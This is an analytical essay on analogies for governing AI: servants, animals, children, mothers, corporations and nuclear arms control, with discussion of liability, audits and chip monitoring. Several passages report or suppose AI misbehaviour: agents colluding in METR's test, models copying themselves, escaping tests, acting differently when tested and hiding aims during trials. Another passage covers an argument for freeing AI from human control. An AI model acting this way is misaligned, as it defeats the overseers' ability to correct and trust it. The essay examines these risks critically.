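Madison also expected each branch of government to defend its own powers. The measures give AI no powers of its own to defend, which is safer but makes the comparison with a constitution rather loose. If autonomous AI did have such powers, somebody would still have to be strong enough to enforce the limits on it, which is the gorilla problem again.

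### A servant that somebody owns

Russell said that building superior AI was a little like inviting a more advanced alien species to be our slaves for ever. He meant it as a warning, but the computer scientist Joanna Bryson recommended the servant's role in her 2010 essay *Robots Should Be Slaves*. She used "slave" to mean a servant that people own, and later regretted the word because it inevitably recalls human slavery. She argued that people own robots entirely and determine their goals, either directly or by deciding how they learn. She concluded that a robot should never be considered a person or blamed for what it does.

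For liability, this means that a human or a company always pays. Suppose an AI agent orders 10,000 chairs for an office of ten people. The business that used the agent can't pass the supplier's claim on to the agent, which has no money. The business might have a claim against the developer, and a court would have to divide the cost between them.

Owners have not always paid in full for their servants' acts, though. Under Roman law, if a slave damaged someone's property, the owner could either pay compensation or hand over the slave, so he could lose no more than the slave's value. A similar rule for AI would be nearly useless, because the owner could hand over one copy and keep using the rest. Roman masters also let slaves run businesses with a separate fund, and creditors could often claim only what it contained. A company might want to give its AI agents small funds like these, but the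 public would then bear any loss beyond them. Bryson's model protects the public only if the law rejects such limits.

The main objection to the model is that it assumes the AI has no interests. If an AI could suffer or had aims that mattered morally, owning it would not justify how it was treated. Bryson answers that people decide what to build, so they should not build robots to which they would owe anything. This rule is reasonable for someone who designs each part of a machine, but it is harder to follow for a developer who trains a large model on human writing and can't fully explain the result. There is no agreed test for whether such a system has interests, so a developer could break the rule without knowing it.

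Lawmakers could keep the rule on liability despite this objection. Employers often have to pay for harm their employees do at work, and this doesn't imply that employees have no interests. A court could hold the owner responsible for harm an AI does while a separate law protected the AI from mistreatment.

Kevin Kelly's *Pets, Aliens, Spirits, and Slaves* (The Technium) raises a different objection, that keeping AIs as slaves corrupts the owner even if the AI doesn't mind. Kelly claims that people who mistreat AIs will also mistreat people. He offers no evidence, and it isn't obvious that someone who swears at a translation program will be rude to other people. The concern is more plausible for AI companions that look and talk like people.

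### Which animal?

Kate Darling, a researcher at MIT, prefers to compare robots to animals. In *The New Breed* (2021) she argues that people have long used animals for work, war and company, and that robots are more likely to supplement people, as animals have, than to replace them. According to The Technium, she also thinks law and custom already provide a well-tested framework for the behaviour of pets and working animals, which people could apply to robots and AI.

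Much of this framework is about what an owner should have known. In the Book of Exodus, the owner of an ox that gores someone to death goes unpunished, unless the ox was in the habit of goring and he had been warned. Similarly, under English common law, the owner of a dog usually had to pay for harm it did only if he had been careless or knew that this particular dog was dangerous, while the keeper of a wild animal such as a tiger had to pay even if he had been careful. Many places have since made the law on dogs stricter.

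The choice of animal could therefore decide who wins a lawsuit. In an interview, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra compared training AI to raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee, which might be charming when young but tear your face off as an adult. In *Against most AI risk analogies*, Barnett asks why she chose a chimpanzee when a golden retriever would have been equally valid. He suspects that people pick such comparisons for the image they evoke, not for how closely they resemble AI. Under the common-law rules, the keeper of a chimpanzee would pay for its first attack, while the owner of a retriever with a clean record might pay nothing.

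A dog's first bite is a warning about one dog, but the first serious failure of an AI model is a warning about every copy of it. If a million customers each use a copy, it makes little sense to excuse each customer's first incident because their copy had seemed harmless. The developer will probably learn of the failure first, and only the developer can retrain the model. A dog's owner can train the dog and keep it on a lead, while a customer who pays a monthly fee for an AI assistant has much less influence over its character. The law on animals is therefore a better guide for a farmer who owns a robot than for a customer of a large AI company.

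The comparison does have one advantage over Bryson's. People own animals, but laws still protect the animals from cruelty. AI could likewise have some protection without being free to do what it likes. This would suit people who think an AI's interests might matter but don't trust it with power.

### A child who grows up

Barnett thinks such protection would not be enough for sophisticated AIs. People protect children from abuse but also deny them freedom because children are immature. An AI might plan better than any adult, so immaturity would not be a reason to deny it freedom.

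Barnett's moral case for peaceful disempowerment was that people give grown children freedom and should not refuse it to an equally sophisticated AI just because it runs on chips. He adds a thought experiment in which parents genetically engineer a person to serve them. She has no rights except protection from abuse, and if she develops a wish of her own, even a harmless one like collecting paperclips, they rewrite her brain. Most people would be horrified, but Barnett thinks this is how many researchers propose to treat AI.

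The thought experiment is powerful, but it doesn't show that people should free such a being rather than never create one. Bryson could share Barnett's horror and use it to support her own rule against building robots with interests.

A common reply to Barnett is that we know how children turn out, because parents have raised billions of them and each new child has much the same kind of brain as earlier ones. Most grow up to care about other people, and courts have long experience with those who don't. Developers have no such record for advanced AI. A new model can also differ from the last one far more than a child differs from its parents, so ten years of good behaviour by one model might be little evidence of how its successor will behave.

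Barnett accepts this as a practical reason for caution and would extend freedoms gradually. He denies only that AIs are likely to want something worthless, such as endless digits of pi, and expects them to have rich and varied preferences. He may be right, but an AI with a rich inner life could still be indifferent to people. Parents are protected from their grown children mostly by affection and the law, not by the complexity of the children's preferences.

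Barnett is right that being made of silicon is no reason to deny anyone freedom. But AI's unpredictability is a separate reason, so his argument is stronger against denying AIs freedom permanently than for granting it soon.

Children also grow up slowly and one at a time. If each adult AI had a vote, someone could win an election by starting a million copies the day before. A government could give all the copies a single vote or limit their number, but no government treats human children this way, so the analogy can't guide policy here.

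Freeing an AI would also change who is liable for the harm it causes. Parents don't normally pay the debts of their adult children. If the same rule held for AI, a developer could escape responsibility for a dangerous system by freeing it, and the victims would have to sue an AI that might own nothing. Some form of compulsory insurance would need to be in place before an AI was freed.

### A mother and her baby

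The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, used to stress how rarely less intelligent things control more intelligent ones. Hendrycks quotes him to support the fear that people could end up like tigers and gorillas, which survive only if humans let them. At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, Hinton offered an exception. He said a baby controls its mother because evolution gave her instincts that make her care for it. He proposed building something like maternal instincts into AI, so that it would look after people even once it was much more intelligent than they were, but admitted he didn't know how to do this.

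*Are we their chimps*, an online essay about superintelligence, predicts that a mind with a deep enough understanding of history, philosophy and psychology will become benevolent by itself, and claims that Hinton is moving towards this view. But Hinton wants developers to build in a benevolent instinct, which would be unnecessary if benevolence came with understanding. Russell's argument supports Hinton here. Greater intelligence doesn't by itself give a machine better goals, just as making a self-driving car a better driver doesn't make it refuse to visit addresses divisible by 17.

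Mothers show that a capable creature can be strongly motivated to serve a helpless one, which refutes the claim that greater intelligence always leads to domination. It is harder to say whether developers can learn from this example how to produce such a motive by training.

Maternal care evolved over millions of years because mothers who kept their young alive left more copies of their genes, whether or not the young approved of them. Developers often train AI on people's ratings of its answers, which can reward flattery instead of care. To copy what evolution did, they would have to reward an AI according to how people's lives turned out. Those outcomes take years to learn and are hard to trace to any one answer.

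Experiments with rats are slightly more encouraging. Female rats that have never given birth usually avoid pups or even attack them. After about a week of constant contact with pups, most begin to lick them and carry them to a nest. Experience can therefore bring out maternal behaviour without pregnancy. But rat brains already have the circuits for this behaviour, and an AI has no such circuits unless training on human writing has produced something similar.

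Care is also less reliable in nature than the image suggests. A reed warbler will feed a cuckoo chick much larger than itself, partly because the chick's rapid calls sound like a whole nest of hungry young, a signal that usually comes from the warbler's own offspring. An AI with a similar instinct might become devoted to a chatbot that imitated people in distress. Evolved care is also seldom unconditional. Mothers in many species abandon or kill some of their young when food is scarce, because saving effort for later offspring often passes on more of their genes.

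People adopt unrelated children and love them, so care can extend beyond the relatives it evolved to protect. This supports Hinton's hope that AI could care for a different species. That care would have to last, though, and an AI able to redesign itself could remove the instinct behind it. Hinton answers that a caring mother would not want to stop caring about her baby. This seems right if the instinct is already strong, but it doesn't help developers create it.

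A baby has very little control over its mother. It can get fed by crying, but it can't decide where the family lives. If AI became humanity's mother, people might be safe and well looked after but still disempowered, because AI would make every important decision.

Another writer tries to solve this by proposing a different kind of parent. He rejects the usual picture of AI as humanity's child because it suggests that AI will eventually replace us. Instead, he proposes that AI act as the parent of a maturing civilisation. It would let people make small mistakes, respect values that differ from its own, and withdraw its help as they became more capable.

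This is an attractive description of how a powerful AI should behave, but family life offers little reason to expect it. Human parents step back because their children grow into adults with roughly the same abilities, and because parents grow old and may need help. AI would not age in this way, and people might never match its abilities, so it may have neither reason to give up control.

### Who has to make the case?

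Each analogy puts the burden of proof on a different party. Russell complains that sceptics have not explained why superintelligent AI would necessarily stay under human control. If AI is like a superior species, his complaint is fair, and anyone who wants to build it should first show that it is safe. If AI is a servant, its owner needs no justification for restricting it, so whoever wants to free it has to show that it has interests. If AI is a grown child, freedom is the default, and anyone who wants to restrict the AI has to give a reason. If AI is a loving parent, humans who resist its decisions have to justify their resistance.

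The disagreement is about how likely an AI is to be safe and how much harm each possible mistake would do. If p is the probability that the AI is safe, H the harm from freeing a dangerous AI, and W the harm from restricting a safe one, then freeing it has an expected harm of (1 − p) × H and restricting it has an expected harm of p × W. Freeing it is therefore better only if p is greater than H / (H + W).

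If freeing a dangerous AI (H) would be as bad as failing to free a safe one (W), a probability of safety just above 50% is enough to justify freeing it. If freeing a dangerous AI would be 99 times as bad, people should be more than 99% sure that it is safe. In the servant model, W is zero, at least as far as the AI's own interests are concerned, so no amount of evidence about safety would justify freeing the AI for its own sake. The child analogy makes H look small, because one badly behaved young adult can do only limited damage, while the gorilla problem makes H enormous. None of these analogies is evidence for the values of H and W, and people who argue about whether AI is more like a child or a rival species are often arguing about H without saying so.

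The burden can also differ between systems. Kelly expects thousands of kinds of AI, and a program that only translates menus could remain a servant without great injustice or danger.

For more capable systems, granting freedom gradually could reduce H, as it does when a teenager drives with an instructor before driving alone. A government might let an AI keep a small part of what it earns, and end the arrangement if the AI behaved badly. But an AI could hide its aims during such a trial, as it could hide them from a breeder, so even a perfect record would be weak evidence for giving up the power to stop it.

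## AI compared with companies, bureaucracies and markets

Some writers think AI should be compared with institutions rather than with individuals that have minds of their own, such as gorillas, servants, children or parents. Markets and tax offices already handle more information than any one person could grasp, and people have lived with both for centuries. These writers draw opposite conclusions from the comparison. Some think AI is a familiar kind of tool that society can learn to manage. Others point out that companies already pursue goals that many of the people inside them don't share, and that society has managed companies rather badly.

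### Prices, catalogues and chatbots

Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues argue in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (*Science*, 2025) that it is a mistake to see today's large models as minds in the making. They use "cultural technology" to mean something that passes on what other people have learned, such as writing, print or internet search. A social technology, such as a market, a bureaucracy or an election, coordinates large numbers of people.

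The argument has four steps:

1. Nobody can take in a whole economy or culture, so large societies rely on summaries.
2. A price, an election result and a figure for GDP are all summaries. Each discards most of the detail and lets people act on the rest.
3. A large model is also a summary, made from an enormous body of text and images, and people can use it to rearrange that material in new ways.
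4. AI's effects will therefore resemble those of print, markets and bureaucracies more than those of a new intelligent species.

Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is drawing on thousands of earlier applicants and on the workers who rated the chatbot's answers during training.

Engineers call a summary "lossy" if nobody can recover the original from it, and what it leaves out can matter a great deal. Before 2008, central banks watched a few key variables and paid little attention to housing, where the financial crisis was building. Large models tend to do worst on unusual cases, because developers train them to do well on average. Suppose a benefits office uses a model that handles 99% of ordinary claims correctly but only 60% of unusual ones, and 5% of claims are unusual. The model is right 97% of the time overall, but about two thirds of its mistakes affect the 5%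 of people with unusual claims.

Summaries can also move money from one group to another. Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, give the example of the grain trade in nineteenth-century Chicago. Merchants sorted grain into a few broad grades so that buyers didn't have to inspect every load. The owners of the grain elevators, where farmers sold their crop, could then mix good grain with poorer grain until the mixture barely qualified for the higher grade, and keep the difference in price. Farmers felt robbed but struggled to explain how such a technical system was cheating them. People treated badly by an AI system may have the same difficulty.

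Farrell and colleagues draw their policy lesson from the institutions that made earlier technologies less harmful, such as editors, peer review and libel laws for print, and deposit insurance and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which makes American companies disclose their finances, for markets. People had to campaign for these institutions and keep revising them. Farrell and colleagues also expect a conflict over money between the people who produce information and the companies that distribute it. Writers and publishers have always needed each other and argued over payment, but a few companies that own the largest models would be in a stronger position than most publishers ever were.

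This approach is more useful for finding problems than for choosing solutions. Modern libel law took centuries of experience with print to develop, and the article doesn't identify which institution AI needs first.

### Does the description fit AI agents?

In 2025 Farrell and colleagues wrote that large language models were no more like intelligent agents than library card catalogues were, though they allowed that future systems might be different. By late 2026, supposedly isolated agents had worked together in METR's test, and models had copied themselves in the experiments that Müller and colleagues cite. A catalogue does neither, so the comparison leaves out much of what matters about an agent, though it still fits a model that answers questions.

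In their May 2026 update, published before METR's report, Farrell and Shalizi still called it a "category error" to think of large models as self-motivated agents in the making. They argue that language models don't steadily pursue a goal as an optimiser would, and cite research finding that models become more erratic the longer they reason. They add that even something close to artificial general intelligence would be lossy.

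Both points may be true without settling whether AI is an agent. People are erratic and work from incomplete summaries too, and they are agents. An AI that pursues its task inconsistently could still delete a hospital's records. Farrell and Shalizi's description of AI as a social technology is also compatible with the view that it is an agent, because a company both coordinates people and acts in its own name. Regulators need to know how much a system can do without a person approving each step, and calling it a social technology doesn't answer that.

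### A normal technology that spreads slowly

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also reject the view of AI as "akin to a separate species", which they attribute to both utopian and dystopian writers (quoted in Berkman Klein Center, 2025). They compare AI with electricity instead. Farrell and colleagues avoid that comparison because they think technologies that process information change society differently from steam or electric power.

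Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, expect people and organisations to stay in control of AI, and more and more jobs to consist of controlling it. Their main reason is that useful technologies spread slowly. Power stations opened in the 1880s, but American factories gained little from electricity until about the 1920s, because owners first had to rebuild them around small motors instead of one big steam engine. Similarly, a company that adopts AI has to wait for suitable products, change how its staff work and satisfy regulators. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan says AI's transformative effects will come "over decades".

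The early evidence on jobs is consistent with this. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepts this part of their argument. Growth in the United States had been about average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and pay were rising even in some jobs that had looked vulnerable to automation. These figures show that there was no mass unemployment at the time, but not how long that will last.

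Unreliability is one reason adoption is slow, but reliability could improve abruptly. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish a 100-step job without a mistake only 37% of the time, so a sensible manager would have someone check its work. At 99.9% a step, it will succeed 90% of the time, and the manager might drop the checks. Regulation and office habits would probably change more slowly.

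The online essay *AI is Not Normal Technology* makes a sharper objection by denying that gradual effects make a technology continuous with earlier ones. This seems right, since human disempowerment could take fifty years and still have no precedent. Narayanan and Kapoor also say they are describing the median outcome, while people who worry about AI mostly have much worse outcomes in mind.

### Resilience

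Kapoor and Narayanan don't rely on slow adoption to protect people from criminals, because an attacker can use AI without first reorganising an office. Slow adoption also doesn't protect against an agent that misbehaves during testing, before any customer has it.

Their remedy for misuse is resilience, which means making society better at withstanding and recovering from harm from any source. Governments could pay security experts to find weaknesses in the computers of schools, hospitals and power grids, as technology companies already do with their own products. Governments could also screen orders for synthetic DNA, so that someone who got dangerous instructions from an AI would still struggle to buy the materials.

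Kapoor and Narayanan contrast this with what they call extraordinary interventions, such as a ban on releasing a model. They give three signs of one:

- It restricts an activity because of harm that people expect but that hasn't happened yet.
- It restricts companies whose tools somebody might misuse, instead of the person who misuses them.
- It bypasses the normal democratic process, for example through an emergency order.

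They think a measure that shows more of these signs needs a stronger case. Their evidence includes early attempts to control the internet. The US government once treated encryption software as a weapon for export purposes and investigated a programmer for releasing it. Courts and later administrations relaxed the rules, and encryption became the basis of online banking. For years, people have also been able to download free programs that find software flaws far faster than humans can. Defenders have benefited because they know their own systems best.

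They admit that such transitions were painful. For a time, 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites. They expect AI to put poorly defended hospitals and small government agencies at real risk, and accept that early access to new models could give defenders time to prepare. But they think competitors and freely available models are only months behind the leading companies, so a restriction would gain little time. If they are right, a restriction would be worthwhile only when somebody used those months to repair the hospitals' computers.

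The weakness of resilience is that it depends on many institutions doing their jobs well. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the American government has been bad at this, which is partly why a simple ban looks attractive.

### Companies as slow AI

In *Dude, you broke the future!* (2018), the science fiction writer Charles Stross takes a much darker view of institutions, calling corporations "very old, very slow AIs". A company is artificial, but the law treats it as a person that can own property, sign contracts and sue. It has goals, and it can replace almost anyone who works for it, including its chief executive.

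Stross borrows an idea from AI research called instrumental convergence, which is that agents with very different final goals will tend to seek the same means. Whether a company makes beer or sells life insurance, it has to bring in revenue or a competitor will take it over. It can raise revenue by pleasing customers, but also by getting the law changed in its favour. He compares companies to the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that turns everything it can reach into paperclips because nobody gave it any other goal.

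Stross's main example is the car industry, together with the oil, road-building and insurance businesses that depend on it. He cites a World Health Organization figure of about 1.25 million road deaths a year. No company wants these deaths, but they accompany the effort to sell cars. The example is unfair to the extent that people buy cars because they want to travel. Stross also describes how regulation made cars much safer, noting that they didn't have seat belts as standard in the 1950s or crumple zones in the 1970s.

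In his account, regulation fails in two ways. Regulators sometimes come to serve the industry they oversee, because most people who understand it well enough to regulate it used to work in it. Laws can also arrive too late. The European Union's rule on website cookies came into force in 2011, when companies already had other ways to track people. Both problems would probably be worse with AI, because few people outside the AI companies understand the leading models, and the models change quickly.

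In *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (2017), the writer Ted Chiang makes the same comparison to argue that people should worry less about AI and more about the power of Google, Facebook and Amazon. He discusses Elon Musk's example of a strawberry-picking AI that destroys civilisation to make room for more strawberry fields. Chiang says this AI would lack insight, the ability to step back and ask whether what it is doing is a good idea. He thinks companies lack it too, because markets don't reward managers for using their own judgement about what is good. He concludes that technology billionaires fear a ruthless AI because they have run their own businesses ruthlessly.

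Scott Alexander replied in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (Slate Star Codex, 2018) that the likeness between companies and AI can't show that the fear of AI is absurd. A fusion power plant would resemble a star, but nobody thinks this makes fusion power impossible. Alexander thinks companies and future AIs resemble each other because both pursue a goal without caring about everything else people value. Facebook's employees know that people enjoy seeing their friends in person, but Facebook has no incentive to act on this. He adds that the worry about AI didn't begin in Silicon Valley, since two of its main originators were a philosopher at Oxford and a writer who, he thinks, was living in Chicago.

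Alexander is right that if an organisation full of decent people can pursue a harmful goal, we have reason to take seriously the possibility that a machine with no people in it could too. Some of Alexander's readers defended Chiang by saying that his essay was really about capitalism, which is a fair description of most of it. Chiang's concern about concentrated power doesn't depend on his explanation of why billionaires fear AI.

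In *The Handover* (2023), the political scientist David Runciman compares AI with states and companies. According to a review in Publishers Weekly, he describes states and companies as "artificial persons" with superhuman abilities. They can process more information than any individual and carry on projects for centuries. RCW Literary Agency, which represents him, summarises the book as claiming that they have made people richer, safer and healthier, but may yet destroy us. Runciman expects the future to depend more on how states, companies and AIs deal with each other than on how individuals get on with AI.

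In a review of the book, the Irish politician Paschal Donohoe, then a government minister, objected that states and companies "do not exist independently of voters or shareholders" (Donohoe, 2023). This is true, but voters and shareholders don't necessarily control them. Someone who holds a hundred shares in an oil company has almost no influence over where it drills. The objection is more important for showing how AI could differ from states and companies, since an autonomous AI would need electricity and computers but might have no members.

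### People who can refuse, leak or leave

Chiang mentions in passing that companies don't run by themselves. This is the most important difference between a company and an AI agent, because the people inside a company limit what it can do. Suppose a fraud needs the help of 50 employees, each with a 2% chance of reporting it in any year. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it within a year is about 64%. If three managers can run the same fraud with AI agents that never report anything, the chance falls to about 6%. Developers could train agents to report crimes, but the people who buy the agents might prefer those that don't.

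Employees can also leave. The *Lewis-Runciman transcript* (2023), an interview about *The Handover*, opens with the news that OpenAI's board had fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all of the staff then threatened to quit, and within days he had his job back. A board whose company ran on AI agents could have ignored such a threat. Employees' power to quit limits those at the top, but it improves decisions only when the staff are right and the board is wrong.

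Some people see an advantage in removing this limit. Farrell and Shalizi quote Dean Ball, the main drafter of the Trump administration's plan for AI, who pointed out that a chief executive's orders now lose some of their meaning at each level of management. With AI, he said, the executive will say "jump" and up to millions of agents will ask "how high?"

Farrell and Shalizi make a "hesitant bet" that bureaucracies with AI will be harder to control than either enthusiasts or critics expect. Orders often contain conflicting goals, and somebody lower down has to decide between them. In the 1930s, for instance, the agency that ran American public works had to choose between helping the unemployed at once and stimulating the wider economy. Junior officials also know local facts that their superiors don't, so some of their distortion of orders is useful. And they can distort what an AI reads. Chinese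 provincial officials have manipulated economic statistics because their promotion depended on them, and if their superiors relied on AI-written reports, they would try to manipulate the documents the AI used.

This is a good reply to the claim that AI will make government efficient. It is a weaker reply to the worry, raised by the comparison with oil states, that AI will replace officials who can refuse an order. A ruler who wants to arrest his opponents may not mind agents that make many mistakes, as long as none of them warns the victims.

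Companies also change slowly. Stross notes that Uber had been operating for about eight years when Europe's highest court ruled that it was a taxi service. The delay was hard on taxi drivers, but Uber's business was still recognisable when the ruling came. If a court took eight years to rule on an AI agent, the version it ruled on might have been out of use for seven years.

A company also cannot copy itself. To open a thousand branches, it has to find and train staff for each one, which takes years and gives opponents time to organise. Someone with enough computers could start a thousand copies of an agent in an afternoon. Copying also makes an AI harder to punish. When a court dissolves a company, the staff go elsewhere and their shared routines disappear, but anyone with a backup can restart a deleted AI.

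### Company law, audits and competition

Lawyers and regulators have spent nearly two centuries finding ways to control companies, so it makes sense to ask which of their methods would work on AI.

| Method | Use with companies | Possible use with AI | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company law | A public register, with directors who have legal duties | A register of agents, each with a responsible person or firm | One person may answer for more agents than anyone could supervise |
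| Audit | Outsiders check the accounts | Outsiders test models and read records of what agents did | A model may behave differently during a test |
| Disclosure | Companies report their finances and risks | Developers report accidents and dangerous abilities | Developers may not know about every ability |
| Competition policy | Regulators block mergers or break up monopolies | Regulators do the same to AI companies | Competing agents can still do harm together |

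Company law is the riskiest to copy in full. Britain began registering companies under an act of 1844 and later limited what shareholders could lose if a company failed. This encouraged investment but left some creditors unpaid. If lawmakers made an AI agent a legal person on the same terms, they would cap its owner's losses, as Roman law did for slave owners. Registering each agent under the name of a fully liable owner would avoid this cap.

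Audits and disclosure have the widest support. Kapoor and Narayanan say that people who see AI as a normal technology and people who don't can agree on transparency, auditing and safe harbours, which protect researchers from legal action when they test a system for dangers. When they wrote, the federal government had not yet taken concrete action. Auditing an AI should be easier than auditing a company in one respect, because an inspector can give a model the same task a thousand times and change one detail each time, but can't rerun a bank's last year with a different chief executive. However, an AI might recognise that it is being tested, and a company's auditor can at least question employees who remember what happened.

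Competition law would need new criteria. Chiang observed that Google, Facebook and Amazon had avoided scrutiny because American regulators mostly looked for higher prices, and their services were free or cheap. A free chatbot could similarly gain enormous influence over what people read without breaking any rule about prices. Technical progress might weaken the biggest companies as much as the law would. Farrell and Shalizi expect a less centralised economy if small, cheap models can do much of the work of large ones. However, regulators would then find it harder to know who was running which agents.

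All four methods depend on finding somebody to question, fine or replace. They should work reasonably well on an AI agent that a company owns and can switch off, but very badly on a copy running on stolen computers with no owner. Resilience doesn't depend on finding anyone, because repaired hospital software is harder to break into whether the intruder is a teenager, a foreign government or an AI agent that nobody sent.

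## How analogies enter policy: nuclear weapons and the arms race

People who want to prevent an AI catastrophe usually take the control of nuclear weapons as their model. Digi24's *Bomba atomică nu este un model pentru guvernarea IA*, a Romanian summary of a Foreign Affairs article, lists some of them. Elon Musk has called AI far more dangerous than nuclear weapons. When asked how to regulate AI, Sam Altman often mentions the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites around the world, and CIA director John Ratcliffe has drawn the same comparison. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, recommends a history of the atomic bomb to his employees and has compared himself to Leo Szilard, one of the physicists who worked on the bomb. In September 2026, a candidate for UN secretary-general called for AI rules like those for nuclear weapons, according to Digital Journal's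 *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026).

In the subtitle of *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) goes further and claims that nuclear analogies are steering AI policy "off course". This is a causal claim, so supporting it requires more than showing that powerful people often mention nuclear weapons.

### Cause, justification or accompaniment

An analogy causes a policy if officials would have chosen differently without it. It justifies a policy if they chose for other reasons and then used the analogy to win support. It accompanies a policy if people mention it but it affects neither the choice nor the support. Maas's five stages help locate an analogy's influence, but they don't distinguish between these three cases.

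The political scientist Yuen Foong Khong tried to separate them in *Analogies at War* (1992), a study of the American decisions to fight in Vietnam in 1965. In Khong's account, supporters of the war relied heavily on the comparison with Korea, because American troops had saved South Korea. George Ball, the best-known opponent inside the government, preferred to talk about Dien Bien Phu, where Vietnamese forces had defeated the French in 1954. An essay from the Rockefeller Foundation describes the debate differently. It says some officials thought Vietnam was like Munich, where Britain and France gave in to Hitler in 1938, and others thought it was like Korea, which they saw as a quagmire to stay out of.

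Khong argued that an analogy helps officials define a problem, judge what is at stake and find a response. It also suggests how likely the response is to work, whether it is morally right and what could go wrong. To test whether analogies had influenced the decisions, he looked at what officials said in private, where they had no public to persuade. He also asked whether an analogy fitted the option they chose better than the options they rejected. President Johnson sent troops and gradually increased the bombing of North Vietnam, when he could have withdrawn or bombed as heavily as possible from the start. The Munich analogy explains why he fought, but not why he held back. The Korean analogy explains both, because China had joined that war when American forces approached its border, and Johnson's advisers feared it would do so again.

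This is good evidence but not proof, since an adviser who already feared China might have thought of Korea because of that fear. The method also requires minutes, drafts and memos, which governments often keep secret for decades, and few such records on AI are public yet. So it is much easier to show that an analogy shaped a proposal than that it changed what a government did.

### Forty-three works on the nuclear precedent

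*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 articles and reports that use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI. Hatz searched academic databases and the web for works in English, then followed up the references in those she found. She included works that were mainly about AI and drew explicitly on nuclear technology, its history or its control. She left out works that said little about any nuclear case, made no recommendation about AI, or only asked governments to extend existing treaties to military AI.

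These rules suit a review of lessons, but they favour writers who already think the comparison is useful. A writer who dismissed it in two pages would probably not be among the 43. The review therefore shows how people use the analogy, but not how many experts accept it.

The philosopher Toby Ord drew lessons for AI from the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme that built the first atomic bombs. He found that Soviet spies got hold of its main ideas despite extreme precautions. From this he concludes that an AI developer shouldn't put off safety work until just before it builds a very powerful system, because its rivals would be close behind and leave it little time.

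In the Baruch Plan of 1946, the United States proposed that an international body control uranium and all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, which it saw as a way to preserve America's lead. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose report is also among the 43, infer from this that countries behind in AI will reject any agreement that keeps them behind.

Writers on domestic regulation are more optimistic. They point out that nuclear regulators make operators show in advance that certain risks are below a fixed limit, and suggest that AI developers should have to do the same. Some also recommend nuclear liability law as a model. It makes the operator of a power station pay for an accident but often caps the amount.

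Critics say that AI and nuclear weapons are too different. Unlike a nuclear weapon, which has one use, AI has thousands. It is software, which is hard to detect, and it changes quickly. Private companies build it, and experts disagree about how dangerous it is. Hatz replies that the analogy can be useful without a close likeness. It provides a precise vocabulary for rivalry between great powers, shows what will not work, and makes radical ideas respectable. Niels Bohr asked Churchill and Roosevelt to put atomic energy under international control, so somebody can reasonably propose the same for the most advanced chips.

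Her reply is convincing about vocabulary and radical ideas. An analogy that only adds an option needs no more support than Schaumann's guess about the mice, as long as someone then examines the option on its merits. Her reply is only partly convincing about warnings. Hatz is right that differences between AI and nuclear technology are instructive, since they can show that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI. But the failure of the Baruch Plan is a lesson for AI only if rivals would reject an unequal agreement for similar reasons. The critics' objection still applies to that lesson because it depends on a shared cause.

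Nuclear history is also a single case, and its lesson is uncertain. According to Digi24, the Foreign Affairs article argues that the comparison makes nuclear controls look more successful than they have been. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but this might be partly luck. If the risk of nuclear war had been 1% every year, the chance of getting through 80 years without one would still have been about 45%. If luck did play a part, copying the institutions of those years might not produce the same result.

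### An atomic energy agency for AI

An "IAEA for AI" is the proposal that owes most to the nuclear analogy. In 2023, Altman and two colleagues at OpenAI suggested that the world would eventually need an agency like the IAEA for superintelligence. The agency would inspect any project above a certain level of capability or computing power, check its safety and restrict it if necessary.

The real IAEA dates from 1957. Countries declare their nuclear material, and inspectors measure it, seal it and watch it with cameras to make sure nobody diverts it to weapons. In return, countries that renounce nuclear weapons can get help with nuclear power. The agency has no army, so if it finds cheating, it can only report it to its members and the UN Security Council.

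| Nuclear technology | AI | How well they match |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium and plutonium | Advanced chips | Fairly well, though chips give off no radiation |
| Enrichment plant | Data centre that trains models | Fairly well, since both are large and have peaceful uses |
| Bomb | Trained model with dangerous abilities | Badly, because people can copy a model |
| Inspectors who measure material | Inspectors who count chips and check their use | Partly, since the same chips can run any program |
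| Help with nuclear power | Access to useful AI | Well, if developers are willing to share it |

The main disanalogy is that software is much harder to track than metal. An inspector can discover that plutonium has been stolen by weighing what remains, but a thief can steal a model by copying it, which leaves the original in place.

Supporters reply that inspectors could monitor the chips instead. Only a few companies can make the most advanced ones, and a developer needs a great many to train a leading model. In a study that Hatz reviews, Baker argues that monitoring chips could make verifying an AI treaty about as difficult as verifying a nuclear one, which countries have done before. Governments would have to develop the methods in advance.

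This reply works well for training but less well for what happens afterwards. A model that took 100,000 chips to train may run on a single server, so an agency that watched only large data centres could miss a stolen copy. The amount of hardware needed for training can also fall, whereas physics keeps the amount of plutonium in a bomb within fairly narrow limits. If better methods cut the number of chips by two thirds every year, a model that needs 100,000 today would need about 1,200 in four years. Inspectors would have to keep lowering their threshold and visit many more sites.

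Critics also say that AI has had no Hiroshima to convince governments of the danger. Digi24 reports the argument that recent cases of AI models escaping from tests are too remote from most people's lives to create lasting political pressure. But Hiroshima didn't quickly produce an agreement. The Baruch Plan failed within about a year, the IAEA was founded only after twelve years, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which limits the spread of nuclear weapons, came into force only in 1970. Boudreaux and colleagues think that treaty became possible because by then each superpower could destroy the other, and both wanted to keep the bomb from spreading further. A disaster may be neither necessary nor sufficient for an AI treaty.

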